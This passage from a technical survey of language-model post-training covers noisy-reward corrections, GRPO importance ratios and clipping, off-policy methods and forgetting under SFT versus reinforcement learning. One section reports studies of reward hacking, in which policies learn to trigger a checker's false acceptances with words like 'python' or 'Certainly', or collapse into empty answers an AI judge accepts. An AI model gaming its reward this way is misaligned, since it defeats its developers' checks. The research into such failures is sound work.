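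The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_-$. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by $\rho_-$ (0.2 here) and that of a rejected answer by $\rho_- - 1$ (−0.8). The multiplier averages zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker.

Neither correction can work inside ordinary GRPO, because each assigns one number to accepted answers and another to rejected ones, and GRPO's normalisation turns any such pair back into the original advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation, while El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula and change the divisor.

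These are some of the results from El Mansouri and colleagues on GSM8K, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Model | False positives, false negatives | Correct rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
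| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |

The correction helped in every case, probably by giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty rather than by recovering information about which answers were right. In this version of GRPO, subtracting the group average removes the constant, so the correction only divides every advantage by $J$, and the optimiser largely cancels the other effects of that scaling. The change in weighting would also explain how Llama could do better with corrected noise than with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser.

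Cai and colleagues also tried errors that depend on an answer's format. They set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at 5% or 45%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with one correction and 31.9 with the other. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's normalisation, so that change may account for part of the gain.

A more realistic test estimated the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule-based checker alone gave an average of 41.1, and adding the estimate and the forward correction raised it to 43.1. Using the language model directly as the judge gave only 29.6.

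The corrections help much less when answer keys are wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gave the forward correction the true noise rate and found no consistent improvement on synthetic errors or the database queries. An average error rate doesn't identify which problems have a wrong key, and on those problems the reward favours the key's wrong answer however one rescales it.

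### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A checker's mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen trigger. With the word "python" as the trigger, the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With the opening "Certainly" as the trigger, the share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect.

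The damage roughly followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave. The policy gradient weights errors by their probability too, so a loophole the policy rarely produces does little harm at first. But once the policy finds the loophole, each success makes the next one more likely, so a low initial probability delays the failure without preventing it. In experiments with a language model as judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

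### Corrupted demonstrations

SFT on fixed demonstrations has no such delay, because every wrong demonstration is in the batch from the start. Weighting by probability should help if most similar demonstrations are right. For language models, the clearest test is still the OpenBookQA experiment by Li and colleagues, where $-p$ beat log loss only when the labels contained errors. The experiment covers short answers to familiar questions, so it doesn't show how DFT would treat long solutions with a few wrong steps.

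The idea appeared earlier in robotics, where behaviour cloning, the counterpart of SFT, trains a controller to copy recorded actions. In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2021), Sasaki and Yamashina mixed good and bad demonstrations and weighted each action by its probability under a policy they had already trained on the same data. The resulting controllers came closer to the best behaviour than those trained by ordinary cloning. This works when most demonstrations are good, but it would suppress good demonstrations just as readily if they were the minority.

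*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) avoids that assumption by using a small set of demonstrations known to be clean. A classifier learns to distinguish them from the rest of the data, and its output provides the weights. An unusual but correct action can keep its weight if the clean set contains similar actions, even when the policy assigns it a low probability. The method therefore depends on choosing a clean set that includes the rare cases that matter.

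The literature appears to contain no direct comparison of SFT, DFT and RLVR on the same corrupted labels, or on a dataset with a small harmful minority. The 12,769 maths problems with verified wrong answers would be a good starting point, since correct answers to the same problems exist. SFT would also need a written solution leading to each wrong answer. The experiment should include errors that the model makes often, errors that it almost never makes, and correct answers that are as improbable as those rare errors. Without the improbable correct answers, a method could score well by ignoring everything unusual.

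## The weights that reinforcement learning applies in practice

The gradients derived so far mostly assume that a policy trains on answers it has just sampled. In practice, developers make several, and sometimes many, updates from each batch. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement-learning system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 answers to each of 512 problems and makes 16 updates before sampling again. The last update therefore uses answers sampled from the policy as it was 15 updates earlier.

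### A ratio close to one

Of the four possible denominators, PPO and GRPO use the probability from a few updates earlier, so the ratio starts at one with each new batch and usually stays close to it. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ratio of about 1.0004 during GRPO training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) describes a common small-step regime in which no ratio rises above the clipping range.

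The importance ratio in GRPO is very different from the probability weight that DFT applies to demonstrations. If a token has probability 0.01, DFT gives it a weight of 0.01, while GRPO gives it a weight of about one in the rare cases when the policy samples it.

When the policy does sample a token, the push on its logit has three factors, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts in one formula:

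$$\text{push} = r_t\,(1-p)\,A$$

Here $r_t$ is the importance ratio, $p$ is the token's current probability and $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer. Clipping applies to $r_t$, and group normalisation applies to $A$. The factor $1-p$ comes from the softmax and also appears in SFT.

### Clipping limits rare tokens sooner

PPO and GRPO remove a token's gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. The objective for one token is

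$$\min\big(r_t A,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. In a correct answer, a token stops receiving a push once its ratio exceeds 1.2. In a wrong answer, it stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

A limit on the ratio affects rare and common tokens very differently. *DAPO* gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and loses its gradient above 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the same limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. The logit changes in the table assume that the other tokens' logits stay fixed.

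| Probability when sampled | Upper limit, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Rise in logit needed to reach it | Lower limit, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | none | – | 0.72 |

The limit slows the learning of a rare token but doesn't permanently cap its probability, because the limit moves with each new batch. If every batch raised the token's probability by the full 20%, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5. For that to happen, the policy would have to sample the token in a correct answer in every one of those batches.

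In *DAPO*, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which agrees with the arithmetic. This is partly because tokens with a probability above 0.83 can't hit the limit, but the average is far below that cutoff.

To fix this, *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28. The token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, and needs 16 full steps instead of 22 to reach 0.5. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. With the higher upper limit, the policy's entropy no longer collapsed early in training.

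The effect on accuracy was smaller. *DAPO* adds its changes to GRPO one at a time and reports the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + mild penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dropping problems with no gradient | 50 |

The higher limit accounts for two of the 20 points. This is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, and the gain might differ if the changes were made in another order. Later developers still adopted the higher limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that it helped to retain entropy during a prolonged training run.

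A more radical remedy is to limit how far the probability distribution shifts instead of limiting the ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares a token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first change has a ratio of 100 but moves only 0.1% of the probability, while the second moves 19% with a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the usual range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces DPPO, which limits the shift in the distribution. With a limit of 0.05, for example, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.06 in one batch. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO still applies the same threshold at every position. *DCPO* (2025) keeps the ratio but widens its permitted range for rare tokens.

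All of this assumes that losing the gradients of clipped tokens is harmful, but one result makes that less certain. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clips whole answers instead of single tokens, and it trains more efficiently than GRPO despite discarding about a hundred times as many tokens. The two methods also compute the ratio differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Still, it suggests that the number of tokens a method discards doesn't reliably predict how well it learns.

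### Group normalisation favours rare successes

GRPO's treatment of the advantage works in the opposite direction from clipping. If a share $s$ of the answers to a problem are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the average reward is $s$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. A correct answer exceeds the average by $1-s$, and a wrong one falls short of it by $s$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

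$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) includes a short proof. These are the values for groups of eight:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum over correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
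| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

(Some software divides by a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes out. One success in eight then gets 2.47.)

The only success in a group of eight gets 2.65 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. Much of this difference comes from subtracting the group's average reward, which alone gives advantages of 0.875 and 0.5, respectively. Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the ratio by a further factor of about 1.5.

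The problem as a whole still has less influence than an evenly split one, as the last column shows. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the general rule that the size of a problem's gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Without the division, it would be proportional to $s(1-s)$. With the division, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time has about 1/5 the influence of one it solves half the time, compared with about 1/25 without it.

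But the figure of 1/5 assumes very large groups. With eight attempts per group, 92% of groups for the hard problem contain no success, and the advantage of a lone success can't exceed 2.65. Averaged over many groups, the hard problem then has about 1/18 of the influence of the other problem. When successes are very rare, group normalisation therefore makes up for only a small part of their scarcity.

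The formula also gives a correct answer a larger advantage when few answers to the problem are correct, but not when its method is unusual. If six of eight answers are correct, five by the standard method and one by a new one, all six get the same advantage of 0.58.

### When every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers to a problem score alike, every advantage is zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general version before GRPO existed. For an input $x$ with average reward $V(x)$, they show that

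$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \leq 6 L \gamma\, \sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. When the rewards hardly vary, the gradient is close to zero, even if they are all bad. They prove a similar bound for PPO. SFT has no such limit, because a demonstration supplies a gradient whether or not the model could have written it.

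Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so an input with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues then looked for such inputs in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models by reinforcement learning, using GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of its seven datasets, many inputs had a low reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the outputs for these inputs, while SFT improved them much more. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. A short phase of SFT worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The models were tiny by current standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on model size.

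*DAPO* discards any group whose responses all get the same reward, then samples more problems until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, brought the largest gain the paper lists, raising the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

Dynamic sampling makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help the policy learn the problems it can't solve. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and dynamic sampling discards them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines dynamic sampling with larger advantages on difficult problems, but this still requires at least one correct answer in the group.

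### Does the ratio hold rare tokens back?

Two teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about which tokens GRPO favours. Wang and colleagues argue that the importance ratio reduces the weight of tokens whose probability still needs to rise and increases the weight of tokens that the policy already considers likely. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that rare tokens have too much influence.

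Wang and colleagues start from the fact that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In classical PPO, each action has its own advantage, and the ratio corrects for how often the current policy would take that action. In GRPO, the ratio is the only part of the weight that differs between tokens in an answer, so it determines how the answer's credit is divided among them. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.9 when it was sampled, and other updates have since reduced it to 0.1. Its weight is then only 1/9, even though this is when reinforcement would help most. A token whose probability has risen gets a weight above one until it reaches the clipping limit.

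Their method, ASPO, inverts the ratio for tokens in correct answers, with a cap on extreme values. The token in this example would get a weight of 9 before the cap. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per problem and four updates per batch, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Weight on tokens in correct answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 48.3 |
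| Importance ratio (GRPO) | 61.6 |
| One (wrong answers too) | 63.5 |
| Average ratio of the answer | 64.0 |
| Inverted ratio (ASPO) | 65.0 |

Removing the importance ratio did no harm. Without it, entropy fell more slowly and the model repeated itself less. This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need the ratio when it makes only four updates per batch. The evidence for inverting the ratio is weaker, since ASPO and simple averaging differ by one point. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, the 4B models trained with GRPO and ASPO solved the same number of problems when allowed 64 attempts. With a 30B model, ASPO solved three more AIME 2024 problems and two more AIME 2025 problems than GRPO.

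To study the size of gradients, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They sorted the sampled tokens into four bands by probability, then made one update using only the tokens below 0.25 and another using only those above 0.75. The update from the low-probability tokens closely reproduced the effect of training on all the tokens. It also changed the probabilities of the high-probability tokens more than the update from those tokens did.

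This interference often moved token probabilities in the wrong direction. An update should make the tokens in a correct answer more probable, but slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probabilities above 0.75 became more probable.

They explain the dominance of rare tokens with a bound on the gradient at each layer of the network. The bound is proportional to the token's weight times $1-p$, the same factor that appears in the push on the logit. To conclude from this that rare tokens dominate, they treat the weight as roughly equal to the advantage, which is reasonable because the ratio is close to one.

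### Ratio and gradient size together

Both findings can hold because they concern different factors in the push. The table gives each token an advantage of 1.

| Token in a correct answer | Ratio | $1-p$ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, unchanged at 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rare, fallen from 0.010 to 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Common, unchanged at 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Common, fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
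| Common, risen from 0.90 to 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The factor $1-p$ makes the rare token's push ten times the common one's, while the ratio changes a push by about a tenth in these examples. As Wang and colleagues say, the ratio weakens the push on a token that has fallen behind, but such a token isn't necessarily rare. The token in their example started at a probability of 0.9, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, common tokens were the most likely to move the wrong way.

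The last row also qualifies the claim that GRPO amplifies confident tokens. The ratio of 1.06 makes the push slightly larger than it would otherwise be, but the push is still half of what it was at 0.90 because the softmax gradient shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. Any runaway effect within a batch must therefore come from tokens that are still well below certainty.

Rare tokens dominate policy-gradient updates as a group, but each one has little influence, so the method is slow to learn a rare answer. Suppose that at some position one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. In a hundred samples, the common token appears 90 times with a push of 0.1, for a total of 9. Each rare token appears once with a push of 0.99, so the ten together supply 9.9, slightly more than the common token. But each rare token supplies only about a ninth of the common token's total.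 If just one of the ten is useful, the model learns it slowly, while the other nine add interference.

Yang and colleagues reduce the interference in two ways. The first method multiplies the advantage by $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token at 0.01 keeps 70% of its weight and a token at 0.9 keeps 97%, so rare tokens lose far less weight than under DFT. The second method updates on tokens with probabilities below 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so that the later updates can correct any damage from the earlier ones. Training collapsed when they reversed the order.

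On the logic puzzles, the two changes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct relative to plain GRPO by 36% and 39% separately, and by 46% together. In mathematics, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.6 to 1.3 points, and combining the changes didn't help further. The first method is also sensitive to the value of $\alpha$. On the puzzles, values outside the range 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than no reweighting, while 0.1 was best in mathematics.

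Removing the common tokens from training did severe damage, so the policy evidently needs their gradients too. A useful experiment would combine ASPO's ratio with Yang and colleagues' reweighting, because the two changes act on separate factors.

### Old answers need different weights for success and failure

The ratio matters more when developers reuse answers for a long time. Each token's ratio may stay near one while the ratio for the whole answer drifts far from one. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less probable, the probability of the whole answer falls to about 13% of what it was.

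Wrong answers cause the most trouble. If training keeps pushing down a stored wrong answer with a constant weight, the push on each token's logit doesn't fade as the token becomes improbable, because it is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The logits can therefore fall without limit, and the damage spreads through the shared parameters. On-policy training avoids this because the policy stops producing the answer.

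In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) respond with TOPR, a method that gives every correct answer a weight of one, as SFT does, and each wrong answer its importance ratio, capped at one. The next table compares TOPR with other rules, including several whose formulas Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare in *From log π to π*. A ratio of 0.5 means that the probability has halved since sampling, and the clipping range is 0.2.

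| Method | Correct, ratio 0.5 | Correct, ratio 2 | Wrong, ratio 0.5 | Wrong, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with no ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CISPO | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ASPO, before its caps | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DGPO, simplest setting | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Ratio cut off at one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two methods use the ratio for the whole answer, while GRPO, CISPO, ASPO and DGPO use the ratio for a single token. CISPO uses "soft clipping", which keeps a gradient for tokens whose ratio is outside the clipping range. Fu and colleagues object that its weight for a wrong token stays at 0.8 however improbable the token becomes. Their method, DGPO, shrinks that weight towards zero.

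Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR by sampling 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 3 8B and training on this fixed set. REINFORCE without an importance ratio improved at first, then collapsed into mostly unusable output. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR kept improving, and did better when trained on both wrong and correct answers than on correct answers alone.

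Giving correct answers full weight helped most when they were scarce. The many updates against wrong answers then also lower the probability of correct ones. TOPR recovered from this drop, but the ratio capped at one did not, because the capped ratio gives a correct answer less weight as that answer becomes less probable. When correct answers were plentiful, the two methods performed about equally, and the capped ratio reached a slightly higher peak.

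The ordinary importance ratio, with no cut-off, also matched TOPR under the default settings. It failed only when Le Roux and colleagues both raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened a separate limit on gradient size. Under those settings, 31% of the trained model's solutions were unusable, compared with 12% before training. The cut-off thus mainly protects against bad training conditions.

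*ASymPO* (2026) supports the emphasis on balancing positive and negative updates. It trains on old answers without knowing how probable they were under the policy that generated them, so it cannot compute importance ratios. Training collapsed on all three model families tested when successes and failures had equal weights, but it stayed stable with two methods that rebalance the updates.

TOPR gives atypical correct answers full weight without strengthening the push against atypical wrong ones. It uses the reward to distinguish the two, so if the checker accepts a wrong answer, TOPR trains on it with full weight, as SFT would.

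### Expert demonstrations inside reinforcement learning

Some developers add demonstrations from a stronger model to reinforcement learning so that the policy can learn solutions it would never sample. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 20,000 maths problems while adding an SFT loss on 5,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. R1's solutions are about nine times as long as the model's own, so they contain a lot of unfamiliar style.

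With ordinary SFT weights on the expert tokens, the policy's entropy rose sharply, which Zhang and colleagues interpreted as disruption of its established habits. They then applied importance weights. Because they assumed that the expert's probabilities were all one, each token's weight was the policy's own probability for it, as in DFT. Entropy collapsed to well below its level in reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The weights had reinforced the expert tokens that the policy already favoured but not the new ones, which made the policy overconfident.

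The CHORD method weights each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token, so the weight is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The gradient on the token's logit is then $p(1-p)^2$. For a token at 0.9, this gradient is 0.009, compared with 0.09 when the weight is $p$ alone. For a token at 0.01, it hardly changes, going from 0.0099 to 0.0098. CHORD therefore does very little to help the policy learn improbable expert tokens, and mostly limits further increases in the probability of tokens that are already probable.

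The weight $p(1-p)$ prevents much of this sharpening. If the expert data contain two answers in the proportions 60 to 40, the probability weight eventually gives the majority answer all the probability. Under $p(1-p)$, the updates toward the two answers balance when $0.6(1-p) = 0.4p$, so the policy settles at 60 to 40. With three answers, some sharpening remains. Proportions of 50, 30 and 20 settle at about 61, 35 and 3, so the rarest answer still nearly disappears.

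Zhang and colleagues compared CHORD with several alternatives, including a version that uses ordinary SFT weights and gradually reduces the influence of the demonstrations:

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Average length in maths, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| GRPO only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
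| SFT weights, fading out | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| $p(1-p)$ weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

In mathematics, the $p(1-p)$ weights did about as well as the fading SFT weights, so the token weight has no clear advantage there. The $p(1-p)$ weights did much better on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that they preserved more of the model's other abilities. With SFT weights, the model copied R1's long-winded style almost completely, while with $p(1-p)$ weights it gained as much accuracy using less than half as many tokens. Evidently, much of what the $p(1-p)$ weights suppressed was style that the model didn't need.

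## Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Training a model on something new often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several teams have trained the same model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning, and found that the model forgets more with SFT. Importance weighting could be the reason, since reinforcement learning seldom updates on answers to which the model assigns low probability. But the two methods also differ in who wrote the training text, whether they penalize wrong answers, and whether the training signal depends on wording.

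### Seven tasks in a row

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence, including school science, geometry and medical images (PathVQA). Their forgetting score is the difference between the model's final accuracy on a task and the best accuracy it had reached on that task, averaged over the tasks. RLOO and ReMax are policy-gradient methods that use different baselines from GRPO.

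| Training | Average, seven tasks | Forgetting | PathVQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| SFT, one task at a time | 54.0 | −10.4 | 62.2 | 30.6 |
| SFT, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 61.6 | 33.2 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 41.3 | 48.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 33.3 | 35.4 |

The gap in forgetting is large, but the comparison is uneven. GRPO gained half as much as SFT on PathVQA, and a model that learns less can be expected to forget less. SFT also used a learning rate ten times higher. ReMax lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, so reinforcement learning doesn't always protect general abilities.

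Lai and colleagues tested two explanations by removing parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the average over the seven tasks was 59.5, and without written reasoning it was 59.4, so they concluded that neither is the main cause. They are probably right about the penalty, though training without it became unstable on the last three tasks and had to be restarted from earlier checkpoints.

Removing written reasoning had large, opposite effects on two tasks, which partly cancel out in the average. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 63.8 on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, but fell from 38.4 to 23.8 in geometry. After SFT on all tasks together, geometry accuracy fell from 37.7 to 18.1. Geometry was in the training data, so forgetting can't explain that drop. Learning to answer without showing any working may lower geometry accuracy under either method.

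### The reward-variance account

Lai and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to implicit regularisation. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's predictions on earlier tasks. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{risk of an RL update}] = \text{Var}(r) \times \text{risk of the SFT update} + \text{error}$$

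where $r$ is the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The variance appears because a policy gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by the advantage, the risk squares the update, and the average squared advantage is the variance of the reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds half the time, the variance is 0.25. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.09. Reinforcement learning is therefore selective, with small updates on problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves (the same effect that makes its gradients vanish when rewards don't vary).

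This account has a serious problem, because GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average squared advantage is then one whenever the rewards vary, so the variance drops out of the formula. RLOO and ReMax don't divide by the standard deviation, and one caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO while the other caused more. The theorem also compares single updates, but a model learns less from a smaller update, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount.

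Another of their experiments also fits the account poorly. Before each task, they removed the problems on which every sampled answer failed. By their reasoning, such problems contribute mostly noise, but removing them increased forgetting from −2.3 to −4.5. (The filter may also have removed problems that the model would have learned to solve later in training.)

### Distance from the starting model

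Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with GRPO kept almost the same scores on old tasks, while those trained with SFT lost more and more, especially in mathematics. This is much better evidence that SFT causes more forgetting, since neither the learning rate nor the amount learned can easily explain the difference.

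To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a small image task in which a network labels pictures of digits. Any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so any even digit is an acceptable answer for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

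They also tested whether this strong correlation was causal by changing the SFT labels. Among all the labellings that are always correct, they calculated the one closest to the original network in KL divergence and used it for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. So SFT can preserve old abilities as well as reinforcement learning if it has the right targets.

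Shenfeld and colleagues next asked what keeps reinforcement learning close to the starting model. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE trained on the model's own samples, while SFT and SimPO trained on fixed answers. GRPO and SimPO used both right and wrong answers, and the other two used only right ones. The two methods that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less, whether or not they used wrong answers. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters more than negative examples, although it comes from one task.

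Importance weighting is part of this explanation, because even the simplified REINFORCE weights each correct answer by how often the model samples it. The earlier policy gives 50% to answer A, 10% to answer B and 40% to answer C, and only C is wrong. If we keep the correct samples and refit the model to them, A remains five times as likely as B.

| New policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the start |
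|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted to its own correct answers | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Copies a teacher who always writes A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Copies a teacher who always writes B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

All three policies are always right. The first has the lowest KL divergence of any policy that never answers C, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general for rewards of 0 or 1. SFT can end up close to the starting policy or far from it, depending on the teacher.

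They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest correct policy, but the proof treats training as repeated rounds of filtering and refitting. Small gradient steps on the logits behave differently. In the earlier calculation for this example, by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 96% and B has fallen to 3%. The KL divergence is then 0.55, compared with 0.46 if C were at 1% but A and B had kept their original proportions. Reinforcement learning therefore stays fairly close to the starting policy while still sharpening it.

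Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a change on the new task should disrupt old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Changing only the loss

If large updates on improbable tokens cause forgetting, limiting those updates should help even when the demonstrations stay the same. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) tests this by limiting how far each token's probability can move. Compared with standard SFT, clipping led to 11.54% less forgetting on tasks outside the training data. After later reinforcement learning, it also improved results on tests of agents by 7.09%.

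*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (PSFT; Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) applies PPO's clipped objective to demonstrations, with every advantage set to one. It computes each token's importance ratio against a copy of the model refreshed every few updates. After each refresh, a demonstrated token starts with a weight of one, as in SFT, and loses its gradient once its probability has risen by 28%. Unlike DFT, PSFT starts atypical tokens at full weight, but it limits how fast their probabilities can rise.

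Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long maths solutions and tested it on competition problems and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 | 8.75 | 73.94 |
| SFT | 22.08 | 23.02 | 54.42 |
| SFT, a quarter of the learning rate | 21.25 | 22.50 | 68.87 |
| PSFT | 19.38 | 21.98 | 73.03 |
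| PSFT, three times the learning rate | 22.50 | 22.92 | 71.32 |
| Importance-weighted SFT | 17.64 | 20.31 | 43.92 |
| DFT | 10.73 | 10.10 | 47.34 |

Most of PSFT's large advantage over SFT disappears when SFT uses a lower learning rate. At a quarter of the rate, SFT recovered about three quarters of the lost IFEval score, and its score on each maths test dropped by less than a point. The fairest comparison with that run is the faster PSFT run, which scored slightly higher in maths and 2.5 points higher on IFEval. This suggests that clipping has a modest benefit of its own. Clipping also slows learning, which may explain some of the 11.54% reduction in forgetting seen with clipping.

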